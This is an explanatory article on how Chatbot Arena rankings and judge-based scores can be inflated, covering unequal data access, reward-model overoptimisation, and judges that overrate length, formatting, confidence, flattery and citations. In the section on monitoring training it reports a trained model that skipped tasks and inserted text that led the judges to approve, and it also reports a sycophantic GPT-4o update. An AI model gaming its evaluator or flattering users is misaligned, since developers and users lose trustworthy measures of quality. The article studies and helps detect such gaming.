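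In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena now uses the label "preliminary" and applies it to any score based on votes collected before the model's release, however many versions the developer tested. The policy does not specify how many fresh votes are enough to remove the label.

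### Unequal access to arena data

Developers also get data from battles. A company that serves its model through its own API can record every prompt that Arena's visitors send to the model. According to Singh and colleagues, developers whose models run on someone else's servers often had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving their models.

The researchers estimated from each company's share of battles that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%. OpenAI's models had answered about 1.24 million prompts, while models from the non-profit Allen AI had answered about 22,000. These figures indicate how much data each company could have collected, but not how much it kept or used.

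Arena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The two open categories add up to 38.6% in the May revision, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the distribution is fair.

Part of the imbalance came from how often the site showed each model. Singh and colleagues observed a Google model and an OpenAI model each appearing in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. These are rough estimates, since the OpenAI figure comes from a single day with 100 collected battles. Arena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

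Once Arena retired a model from battles, it collected no more data on that model. Singh and colleagues counted 205 public models that had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and it now keeps a public list of them.

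Old prompts are useful partly because visitors submit them again. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. AutoEval may give developers a more direct advantage because it replays prompts from live battles. A company whose existing models took part in those battles may already have the exact prompts its new model will face. Arena does not say whether it excludes such prompts.

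### What training on arena data did

To find out how much arena data can help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere base model with seven billion parameters, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. The copies differed only in the share of examples from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The other examples came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

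The three models then answered 500 English prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena had compiled from difficult visitor prompts. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models also took the MMLU exam as a check on general knowledge.

| Share of arena data | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B | Relative gain | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | – | 66.5% |
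| 30% | 42.7% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 112.3% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on arena data produces gains specific to the arena, which they call overfitting. They consider the estimate conservative because they did not tune the training and had less data than the largest companies could collect.

Arena replied that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, with no human votes, so it did not support any claim about performance on Arena. Singh and colleagues had justified the test by its 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. Arena's objection is sound for human ratings, because a correlation across existing models does not establish that people would also have preferred the answers of a model trained on arena data.

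The objection is much weaker for a provisional score, which also consists of a judge's verdicts on replayed arena prompts. The experiment shows that arena data can greatly improve a model's results with one such judge. It can't show how much of the improvement people would have noticed. The flat MMLU score doesn't show this either, because an answer can become clearer or more useful without the model knowing more facts. The experiment also didn't include other realistic chat data for comparison, which might have helped almost as much. The starting model was weak, and a leading model that has already been through extensive post-training would probably gain far less.

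### What developers can now learn about the judge

AutoEval makes it much easier to test many versions because it does not need visitors' votes on each one. Arena suggests using AutoEval to "shortlist the most promising models from a large pool" before a full live evaluation. Arena does not say which developers may do this, how many versions they may submit, or whether readers will learn how many were submitted.

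Shortlisting versions by judge score is sensible if the developer then uses human votes to make the final choice. Suppose a developer has 100 versions, keeps the five that the judge scores highest, and releases the one that does best in a private test with human votes. Because the developer chose the five finalists for their AutoEval scores, those scores contain the judge's bias, unlike the human votes. If Arena then published an AutoEval score for the released model, that score would probably be too high, even with new prompts. A preliminary score based on the private test's votes would avoid this problem, although luck would still inflate it somewhat because the developer released the best of five.

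A developer can also learn about voters from Arena's data. Arena gives developers who test unreleased models conversation data to help them improve their models, though it is unclear from the policy whether this includes the votes. Arena also publishes part of its data. Singh and colleagues gathered about two million public battles from April 2023 to August 2024, roughly 10% of them with the prompts and answers. Those 200,000 or so battles are far fewer than the millions behind Arena's reward model, but probably enough to train a rough substitute.

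With such a substitute, a company could compare any number of versions on its own computers. How much this would inflate the AutoEval score depends on how strongly the two reward models' errors are correlated. In the earlier example of 20 versions, suppose both reward models have an error spread of 10 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the version that the substitute scores highest will have an expected AutoEval lead of about 20 points, of which 13 are real. The inflation is about 7 points, half of what selection with Arena's own judge would produce. If the errors were unrelated, selection would cause no inflation. These estimates don't apply to using the substitute as a training target, because training can create new kinds of answers instead of choosing among existing versions.

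As of late October 2026, there appears to be no public case of a developer tuning a model to AutoEval. Arena's leaderboard changelog lists none from the launch on 30 July to 26 October. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the score had existed for just three months and a company that selects versions with its own reward model leaves no trace on Arena's site.

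## Judging how far training against a judge has gone

Training against a judge can lead a model to write answers that none of the finished versions would have written, including some that the judge scores far too highly. A moderate amount of training usually improves the model, but with too much, the judge's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls. A developer can easily miss this overoptimisation because the judge's score is also the main measure of progress.

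### How a judge's verdicts become a training signal

Best-of-n is the simplest method. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. This selection doesn't change the model's parameters. The developer can do this for each user request, or collect the winning answers and train the model to imitate them.

Reinforcement learning changes the parameters directly. One round has four steps:

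1. The model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The judge scores every answer.
3. The software compares each score with the average for the same prompt.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

Suppose four answers to a prompt score 1, 2, 2 and 3. GRPO, a common algorithm, subtracts the mean of 2 from each score and divides by the standard deviation of 0.71, which gives −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the fourth answer and less likely to produce the first. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

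Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no scores, only pairs of answers and a verdict on each pair from a person or a judge. The software keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For each answer, it divides the trained model's probability of writing that answer by the reference's probability and takes the logarithm. With a for the preferred answer's log ratio and b for the rejected one's, training reduces

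loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−λ(a − b))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with λ(a − b) as the difference in strength. The constant λ (usually written β) determines how far the model has to move, and a small λ allows much more drift. To predict a verdict with 90% confidence, the model must make the preferred answer 81 times more likely relative to the rejected one if λ is 0.5, but about 3.5 billion times if λ is 0.1. The probability of an answer several hundred words long can change by that much through small shifts in the probability of each word.

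Original DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs. In online DPO, the current model generates new pairs in every round, and the judge picks the better response in each.

### Why the answers drift

A reward model used as a judge is trained on answers that particular models wrote at a particular time. Early in training, the new model's answers resemble those, and the judge is about as reliable as its test results suggest. But training amplifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose 2% of the model's answers open by restating the question, and the judge slightly overrates this. Those answers score above the average for their prompts slightly more often than they should, so each round of training makes the habit more common. Eventually most answers may have it, along with other habits that the judge overrates. The judge will have been trained on few such answers, so its scores become less reliable as training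 continues.

KL divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model. To estimate it, the developer samples answers from the trained model, takes the logarithm of how much more likely each one is under the trained model than under the starting model, and averages the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 4 nats means a typical answer from the trained model is about e^4, or 55, times as likely as it was under the starting model.

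Best-of-n needs no sampling, because its divergence follows from n. An answer that scores higher than a share u of the starting model's answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely to reach the user. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence therefore grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further because every update builds on the last. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that, without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

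*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) explains a different reason DPO can drift. DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the pairs, which are a tiny fraction of what a model could write. In the paper's example, a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory verdicts, one for the first answer over the second and one for the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever those two answers are equally likely, even if the model almost always writes the third answer, which nobody has judged.

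### Gold reward rises, then falls

Having people vote at every stage of many training runs would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had six billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as the judges. They then optimised language models against the small judges and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

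The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's reward set to zero, it followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the judge's errors lower it later. Both depend on the judge and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

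For best-of-n with illustrative constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. For large n the divergence is close to log n − 1, so reaching the peak takes about e^5, or 148, answers per prompt. The last column of the table assumes that the judge's score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. In the experiments the score rose roughly in a straight line, but the fit was too loose for accurate prediction.

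| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.6 |

At d = 3 the gold reward is a quarter below its peak, and choosing the judge's top answer from 22,000 per prompt gives no better a result than choosing from six. The judge's score triples between those two points. The score already overstates the gain at d = 1, well before the peak, so an inflated score doesn't prove that training has gone too far.

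The gold model is a convenient stand-in for voters, but it can't replace them. Its scores don't vary with fatigue or contradict each other, as people's votes can, and in this study it was built in the same way as the judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also note that their set-up leaves out another source of error, which is that people sometimes choose answers that only look right. The general shape of the curves is better established than any particular peak.

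### How much optimisation a judge can support

Larger judges and more training data both helped in these experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons behind the judge. Their argument starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If true quality follows a normal distribution and one answer reveals nothing about another, the data can only help a developer find the best of those 2M. A limit of K nats on the divergence restricts the gain separately. Together these give

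gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit on real gains, but it can still exploit the judge's errors. The safe divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data adds at most about 0.7 nats. By this reasoning, a judge trained on five million votes could support at most 3.2 nats more than one trained on 200,000.

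The experiment used 1,000 prompts from a public Arena dataset, but a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the verdicts. Aouad and colleagues trained judges on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n achieved with each judge. For the smallest judge, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. Log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two. The square root of M explained only 80.3%. The pattern also held when a third of the verdicts were wrong.

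This study involved no human voting, and its tests covered only best-of-n and a reweighting of existing answers. The theory also doesn't account for reward models' ability to learn something about one answer from verdicts on others. Its formula describes how the limit grows, but a developer can't use it to find a safe stopping point.

Win rates also peak with direct methods. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third related method, each with seven values of λ. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose limits on divergence, the models did best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model declined soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

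Among models of the same size, the usual training statistics, loss and accuracy on preference pairs, did not predict the win rate. GPT-4 was used in place of human judges throughout, so these results also reflect one automatic judge's assessment of a different kind of optimisation.

### Judges that look accurate but train poorly

A judge can agree well with people overall and still be bad at choosing among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, analysed 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data across the whole set, but only 0.27 within single prompts.

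The difference arises because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. A judge that recognises this will look accurate overall, but this doesn't help it choose among the four answers. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. This method found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reinforcement learning also depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. In the GRPO example above, adding five points to all four scores would change nothing, because the software subtracts the average.

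Ties made matters worse because GPT-5 gave two answers the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%, although the test included some easy pairs. Direct comparison did not keep this advantage in a stricter test with four answers. A newer judge, GPT-5.2, reached a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the improvement on a sample of 500 prompts. A developer should therefore measure this correlation for the judge in use. A value of about 0.4 corresponded to roughly half the possible improvement. The study collected no new human votes and trained no models, so applying its results to training is an inference.

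Even a judge's accuracy on answers to the same prompt may not be enough to predict how good a model it will train. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using online DPO with judges that either reasoned before giving a verdict or gave it at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that didn't reason produced the model with the higher peak rating from a gold judge. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better model than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

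That gold judge also judged without reasoning, so it may have favoured models trained with judges like itself. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, the models trained with non-reasoning judges won 42, which is too close to half to confirm their advantage. It is safer for a developer to choose a judge by testing the models trained with it than by its accuracy on old answers, which is an unreliable guide.

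### What a developer can watch during training

KL divergence is the easiest quantity to monitor because the software can calculate it from the model's own probabilities. A sudden rise shows that the model is changing quickly, but not whether it is improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that a model can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. Divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, since reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n for the same progress.

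There is no known safe limit on how far training against a judge can go. In one of the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the loosest setting led to the highest gold rating. A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

A second judge not used in training can give a more direct warning. The developer scores the same answers with both judges at regular intervals and investigates if the training judge's score keeps rising while the second judge's falls. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported this pattern in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* for training judges that scored answers without reasoning first. Most of the trained models reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge,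 while the score from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, eventually fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

The warning fails when both judges have the same weakness. With judges that reasoned first, the gold score also rose, so the training seemed to have worked. The researchers then read 100 answers from one of the models and found that it consistently skipped the task and added text that led the judges to approve. These answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard's second version, this eight-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so a judge from another developer might not have been fooled, although even meaningless text can fool some judges.

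Drift in style is easy to measure and sometimes reveals flaws the judges miss. A developer can track answer length, repetition, refusals and the share of answers that begin the same way. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of one model's best-rated stories opened with the same line, a flaw that the model's high gold rating did not reflect.

*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) describes an attempt to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model's Chinese essays sound less machine-written. An LLM judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared each pair of the model's essays twice, with their order swapped, and the pairs with consistent verdicts became DPO training data. After training on 89 pairs, the model won 18 of 24 comparisons with its earlier version, lost two and tied four, a win rate of 83.3% with ties counted as half. Repetition also disappeared. But a length check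 showed that after training on 240 pairs, the model's median essay had shrunk to 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the consistent pairs, and DPO amplified this tendency.

Qian repaired part of the damage by also training the model to reproduce the preferred essays, and the repaired model had a win rate of 77.1%. No human checked either win rate. GLM-5.3-Flash, the judge that labelled the training pairs, also decided the comparisons, which used only eight new prompts. The study's two small rounds of human judgments concerned earlier experiments. The results show that the model learned to satisfy GLM-5.3-Flash, but not whether readers would agree with that judge.

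Style checks can only find changes that somebody thought to measure, so they would miss essays that kept their usual length and layout but contained more false claims. They can also raise false alarms, since people may like the new style. When a style measure moves sharply, someone needs to read the answers.

Collecting a small number of human comparisons at regular points in training addresses the question that the other checks leave open. People compare answers from the current model with answers from an earlier one, without knowing which is which. The difficulty is collecting enough comparisons. The table shows how many a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% significance level, excluding ties.

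| Share of people who prefer one model | Lead in rating points | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 47 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 |
| 55% | 35 | 783 |
| 51.4% | 10 | about 9,500 |

Qian gives somewhat higher figures of 60 comparisons for a 70% preference and 300 for a 60% preference. By either set of figures, a few hundred comparisons can reveal a serious decline, but not the small differences between neighbours on a leaderboard. A small stream of human votes may also miss a decline that affects only one kind of prompt, and it won't reveal problems that the voters don't notice.

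Developers can also use fresh comparisons to retrain the judge on the model's latest answers. If training covers a total distance d in k stages, with a new judge for each, the reinforcement-learning formula of Gao, Schulman and Hilton predicts a gold reward βd log k higher than with a single judge. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, and the researchers tested neither assumption. Comparisons used to train a judge can't serve as an independent check on it, so the developer has to set some aside.

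## Finding out what is rewarded: length, formatting and confidence

A judge's score doesn't show which features of the answers earned it. The most likely ones are those a reader notices at a glance, such as an answer's length, its formatting and how confident it sounds. Human voters respond to these features too, so an operator has to find out whether the judge rewards a feature and whether it does so more than voters would.

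### How a feature comes to be rewarded

Voters may favour a feature such as length or formatting for two reasons. It tends to accompany good answers, because a model that has understood a question usually has more to explain and organise. Voters may also like the feature for its own sake. For example, a bulleted list is easier to skim than a paragraph, whatever it contains.

The reward model then learns from those votes. It is trained only to predict winners, so it will use anything in the text that helps. Length and headings are easy to detect, but detecting a false claim may take knowledge that the reward model doesn't have. When it can't detect the quality that won a battle, it attributes part of the win to visible features that tended to come with that quality.

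Finally, a developer trains a language model to score higher with the judge. As in the earlier example of causal Goodhart, the feature becomes more common without the quality that used to come with it.

Suppose that in past battles between equally strong models, answers with a closing summary beat answers without one 60% of the time. Most of this advantage came from better answers that happened to have summaries. Adding a summary alone would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to only 53%. A judge that can't identify the better answers in any other way will learn the 60% figure. If a developer trains a model to end every answer with a summary, the judge will rate it 70 points above an equally strong rival that never writes summaries. Voters will rate it only 21 points above that rival, so the provisional score will be 49 points too high.

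Later votes can expose those 49 points but not the other 21, because voters award them as well, even if the summaries add nothing.

### Length and formatting

Arena's operators first measured these effects in August 2024, when users were asking why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The analysis in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the Bradley–Terry model, a method now known as style control. With strengths a and b as before, the formula becomes

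P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γz)))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight that voters give it. The software estimates γ and the strengths together from the votes. Each additional feature gets its own z and γ.

For length, z is based on the relative difference (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B), where L is the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in an answer. An extra 20 tokens gives a value of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The software then rescales the values so that one unit of z is one standard deviation.

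The estimated γ for length was 0.249. If models A and B are equally strong and A's answer is one standard deviation longer, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.249)), or 56.2%. Multiplying γ by 400/ln 10, or 173.7, converts it to 43 rating points. The standard deviation is of the relative difference in length, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens. If it were 0.3, for example, an answer of 650 tokens would be one standard deviation longer than one of 350.

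The table converts the published values to points per standard deviation. The last column comes from LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 analysis that also included emoji and tone.

| Feature | 2024, all four features | 2024, formatting only | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 | – | 41 |
| Lists | 5 | 19 | 3 |
| Headings | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Bold text | 3 | 10 | 2 |

Length matters far more than formatting in both years. When the analyst leaves length out (middle column), the estimated effect of lists more than triples, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the fit attributes the effect of length to them. A reward model that can't detect quality similarly attributes the effect of quality to features that correlate with it.

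Adjusting for all four features lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar correction to a judge. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the judge's verdicts from the difference in length and other features, then used it to predict the verdicts for answers of equal length. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. At the time, Arena's ratings still included voters' preference for length. If the judge had favored length only as much as voters did, removing its preference should have made the two rankings less alike, so the judge had probably favored length more than voters did.

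Later work suggests that length still matters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. In RSI Arena, a separate project, the longer answer won 72% of the human-voted battles that had a winner. But whether longer or shorter answers are preferred can vary with the judge and the task. The judge in Qian's essay experiment preferred shorter essays, and training against it produced essays far below the requested length.

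### A habit of phrasing

Judges may also reward features much smaller than a heading. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "rather than" in papers on language processing. The phrase was about seven times as common in papers from 2026 as in those from 2019, and even more common in papers that two recent GPT models wrote for the study.

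To find out where the "rather than" habit came from, the researchers examined four public collections of preference data, two judged by people and two by language models. They tested whether the phrase made an answer more likely to be chosen, after allowing for length. They also had four open reward models score sentences with and without the "rather than" clause. Both the raters and the reward models favoured the clause.

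Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that comparing single answers is part of the cause. One such contrast can make an answer look careful, but repeated use in a long text is irritating. Two of the researchers labelled examples without knowing the source, and each found a use that annoyed them in about half of the 2026 papers. Arena votes can miss this kind of problem too, because someone who votes on one answer can't react to a habit that becomes tiresome only after fifty.

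The last step of the mechanism is less certain here. In Tülu 3 8B, an open model with published versions from each stage of post-training, the phrase was no more common after preference training than before it. The researchers think commercial models use it heavily because of their developers' own preference data and objectives, which outsiders can't inspect.

### Confidence

Some evidence supports each step of the mechanism for confident wording, but it comes from different studies, and none of it comes from arena battles.

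In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how human raters respond to confident answers. They used hidden instructions to make five language models answer either cautiously or with authority. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The quality and assertiveness ratings correlated at 0.68. The correlation could be harmless, since good answers may deserve more confidence.

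The results on factual errors are more worrying. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer. Tone therefore affected the crowdworkers' judgments of fact as well as their overall impressions.

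Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test set in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. They added a random confidence rating to the end of each answer. In one version, the two answers were identical except that one had a confidence of 7 to 10 and the other a confidence of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the confident copy a higher score. This is reasonable when the answer is good, but the models also did it for answers that RewardBench lists as worse.

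Leng and colleagues also trained language models with seven and eight billion parameters against ordinary reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Accuracy generally improved, but the models' stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Hosking and colleagues had seen a hint of the same effect. Llama 2, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

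These studies leave several questions unanswered. The crowdworkers rated models from 2023 on summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. Leng and colleagues varied a number at the end of an answer, which ordinary chat answers rarely contain, so phrases such as "it is certain that" might affect a judge's scores differently. There appears to be no public estimate of how many points confident wording adds to an Arena rating or an AutoEval score.

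Arena's factuality ranking offers indirect support for the idea that voters often overlook confident mistakes. By July 2026, Arena had used search agents to check more than two million claims from battles. It found only a weak positive correlation between how much people liked a model and how accurate its claims were. It also noted that a long answer full of facts may seem comprehensive and win the vote while introducing errors. However, Arena did not measure how confident the answers sounded.

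### Flattery and citations

The best-known case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days of its release in April 2025. OpenAI said the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Since the update combined several changes, the case doesn't show how much the user ratings contributed.

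Arena voters show a related preference for cheerful answers, though cheerfulness isn't the same as flattery. In the April 2025 analysis, a language model sorted answers by tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. These raw win rates partly reflect which models wrote the cheerful answers, but a smaller advantage remained after LMArena adjusted for model strength and for the answers' length and formatting. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to visitors who ask a chatbot to insult them.

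Citations can be rewarded in the same way. The *Search Arena* study (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. A reward model can learn to detect citations from the text alone, but checking them requires opening the pages. A developer who trained against a reward model that favors citations could therefore get more of them without better sourcing.

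### What style control can and can't correct

Style control lowers the rating of a model that wins partly through length. By the 2024 estimate, a model whose answers are on average half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' loses about 22 points. But the method corrects only for measured features, and the first version did not include tone. When LMArena added tone and emoji in 2025, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 model that Meta had tuned to human preferences both fell in rank. An operator who had checked only length and formatting would have missed part of these models' advantage.

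Sometimes the fit can't correct for a feature even when it is measured. Suppose one model ends every answer with a summary and no other model ever writes one. The votes then contain no evidence about whether the model wins because of its summaries or because of its strength. Separating the two effects requires battles in which other models sometimes write summaries, or in which this model sometimes leaves them out.

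Style control can also remove credit for real quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Suppose only 15 of the 43 points come from length itself, and the other 28 from the better explanations that longer answers tend to contain. A model that is one standard deviation longer because it explains things well then loses all 43 points, although it deserves to lose at most 15. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational, and planned randomised trials to measure the effects more reliably.

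People also disagree about whether style should count at all. Arena wrote in 2026 that rewarding style is "not an incorrect thing to do", because clear communication is part of a good chat answer. Style control estimates which model would win if the answers were equally long and similarly formatted, but users receive the answers as the models wrote them. Someone choosing a chatbot for customers may reasonably prefer the unadjusted rating. The adjusted rating is probably more useful to a researcher comparing what models know, though neither rating measures knowledge directly.

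A model's rank also depends on which style features are adjusted for. In the 2024 analysis, Claude 3 Opus came 14th when LMSYS adjusted only for length, 8th when it adjusted only for formatting and 10th when it adjusted for both. Style also affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit the default again for its search leaderboard.

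Style control adjusts the ratings but does not retrain the judge, which is its most important limit for a provisional score. Arena says that AutoEval uses the same ranking method as its live leaderboards, but it doesn't mention any correction for length or formatting in its description of the reward model. Suppose the reward model adds 60 points for each standard deviation of extra length, while voters add 43. If Arena applies style control when it combines the two kinds of votes, the human votes will largely determine the style coefficient γ, because they make up most of the data. For a new model whose answers are 1.5 standard deviations longer than its opponents', the judge adds 90 points and style control removes about 65, so about 25 stay in the score. A developer who trains against this reward model will also still get higher scores from it for longer answers, however the leaderboard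 adjusts the ratings afterwards.

Arena's factuality ranking is more direct because it checks the claims themselves. In each battle it checks, the answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins. By default, these results have a weight of 25% and human preference has a weight of 75%. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false, so the ranking doesn't penalize caution. This method can catch a confident mistake in any style, but it covers only claims that can be checked on the web, and it relies on another automatic system whose errors a developer might learn to exploit.

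### Testing a judge by rewriting answers

Style control compares answers that happen to differ in length, and such answers usually differ in other ways too. A rewriting test avoids this by changing one feature on purpose. An operator could run one as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred recent answers from several models, on a broad mix of prompts.
2. Make a second version of each answer that differs in one feature only. For formatting, turn the paragraphs into headings and bullet points and keep every claim.
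3. Have people check a sample of the pairs for claims that were added, lost or changed.
4. Score both versions with the judge and convert each difference in score to a soft vote.
5. Show the same pairs to voters in random order, without saying which version is the original, and compare their choices with the soft votes.

Suppose the operator does this with 400 answers and gets one vote on each pair, leaving ties aside. The judge's soft votes for the formatted versions average 0.62, and people choose those versions 54% of the time. On the rating scale, formatting is therefore worth 85 points with the judge and 28 with voters. The 95% interval for the voters' share runs from about 49% to 59%, so the judge clearly overrates formatting, although the size of the error is uncertain. A model that always formats its answers this way could be overrated by roughly 57 points against opponents that never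 do.

It is hard to change an answer's tone without changing its content. Hosking and colleagues instructed the model to vary its tone, which produced natural answers but also changed their content. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers had to exclude refusals and check error rates again. Leng and colleagues kept each answer exactly the same and added only a confidence rating, which was less realistic.

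Deleting a "rather than" clause also shortens the sentence and removes information, so Zamaraeva and colleagues made a third version that replaced the clause with one of about the same length that contained no contrast. A similar control is useful whenever software does the rewriting. The operator can have the software paraphrase some answers without changing the feature under test. If the judge also prefers these paraphrases to the originals, it is responding at least partly to the software's writing style.

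Showing two nearly identical answers side by side also draws attention to their one difference, so voters could react to it more strongly than in an ordinary battle. The operator can instead pair the original and the rewritten version separately with the same answer from another model, then compare the two win rates. This is closer to what happens on a leaderboard, but it takes about four times as many votes to reach the same precision.

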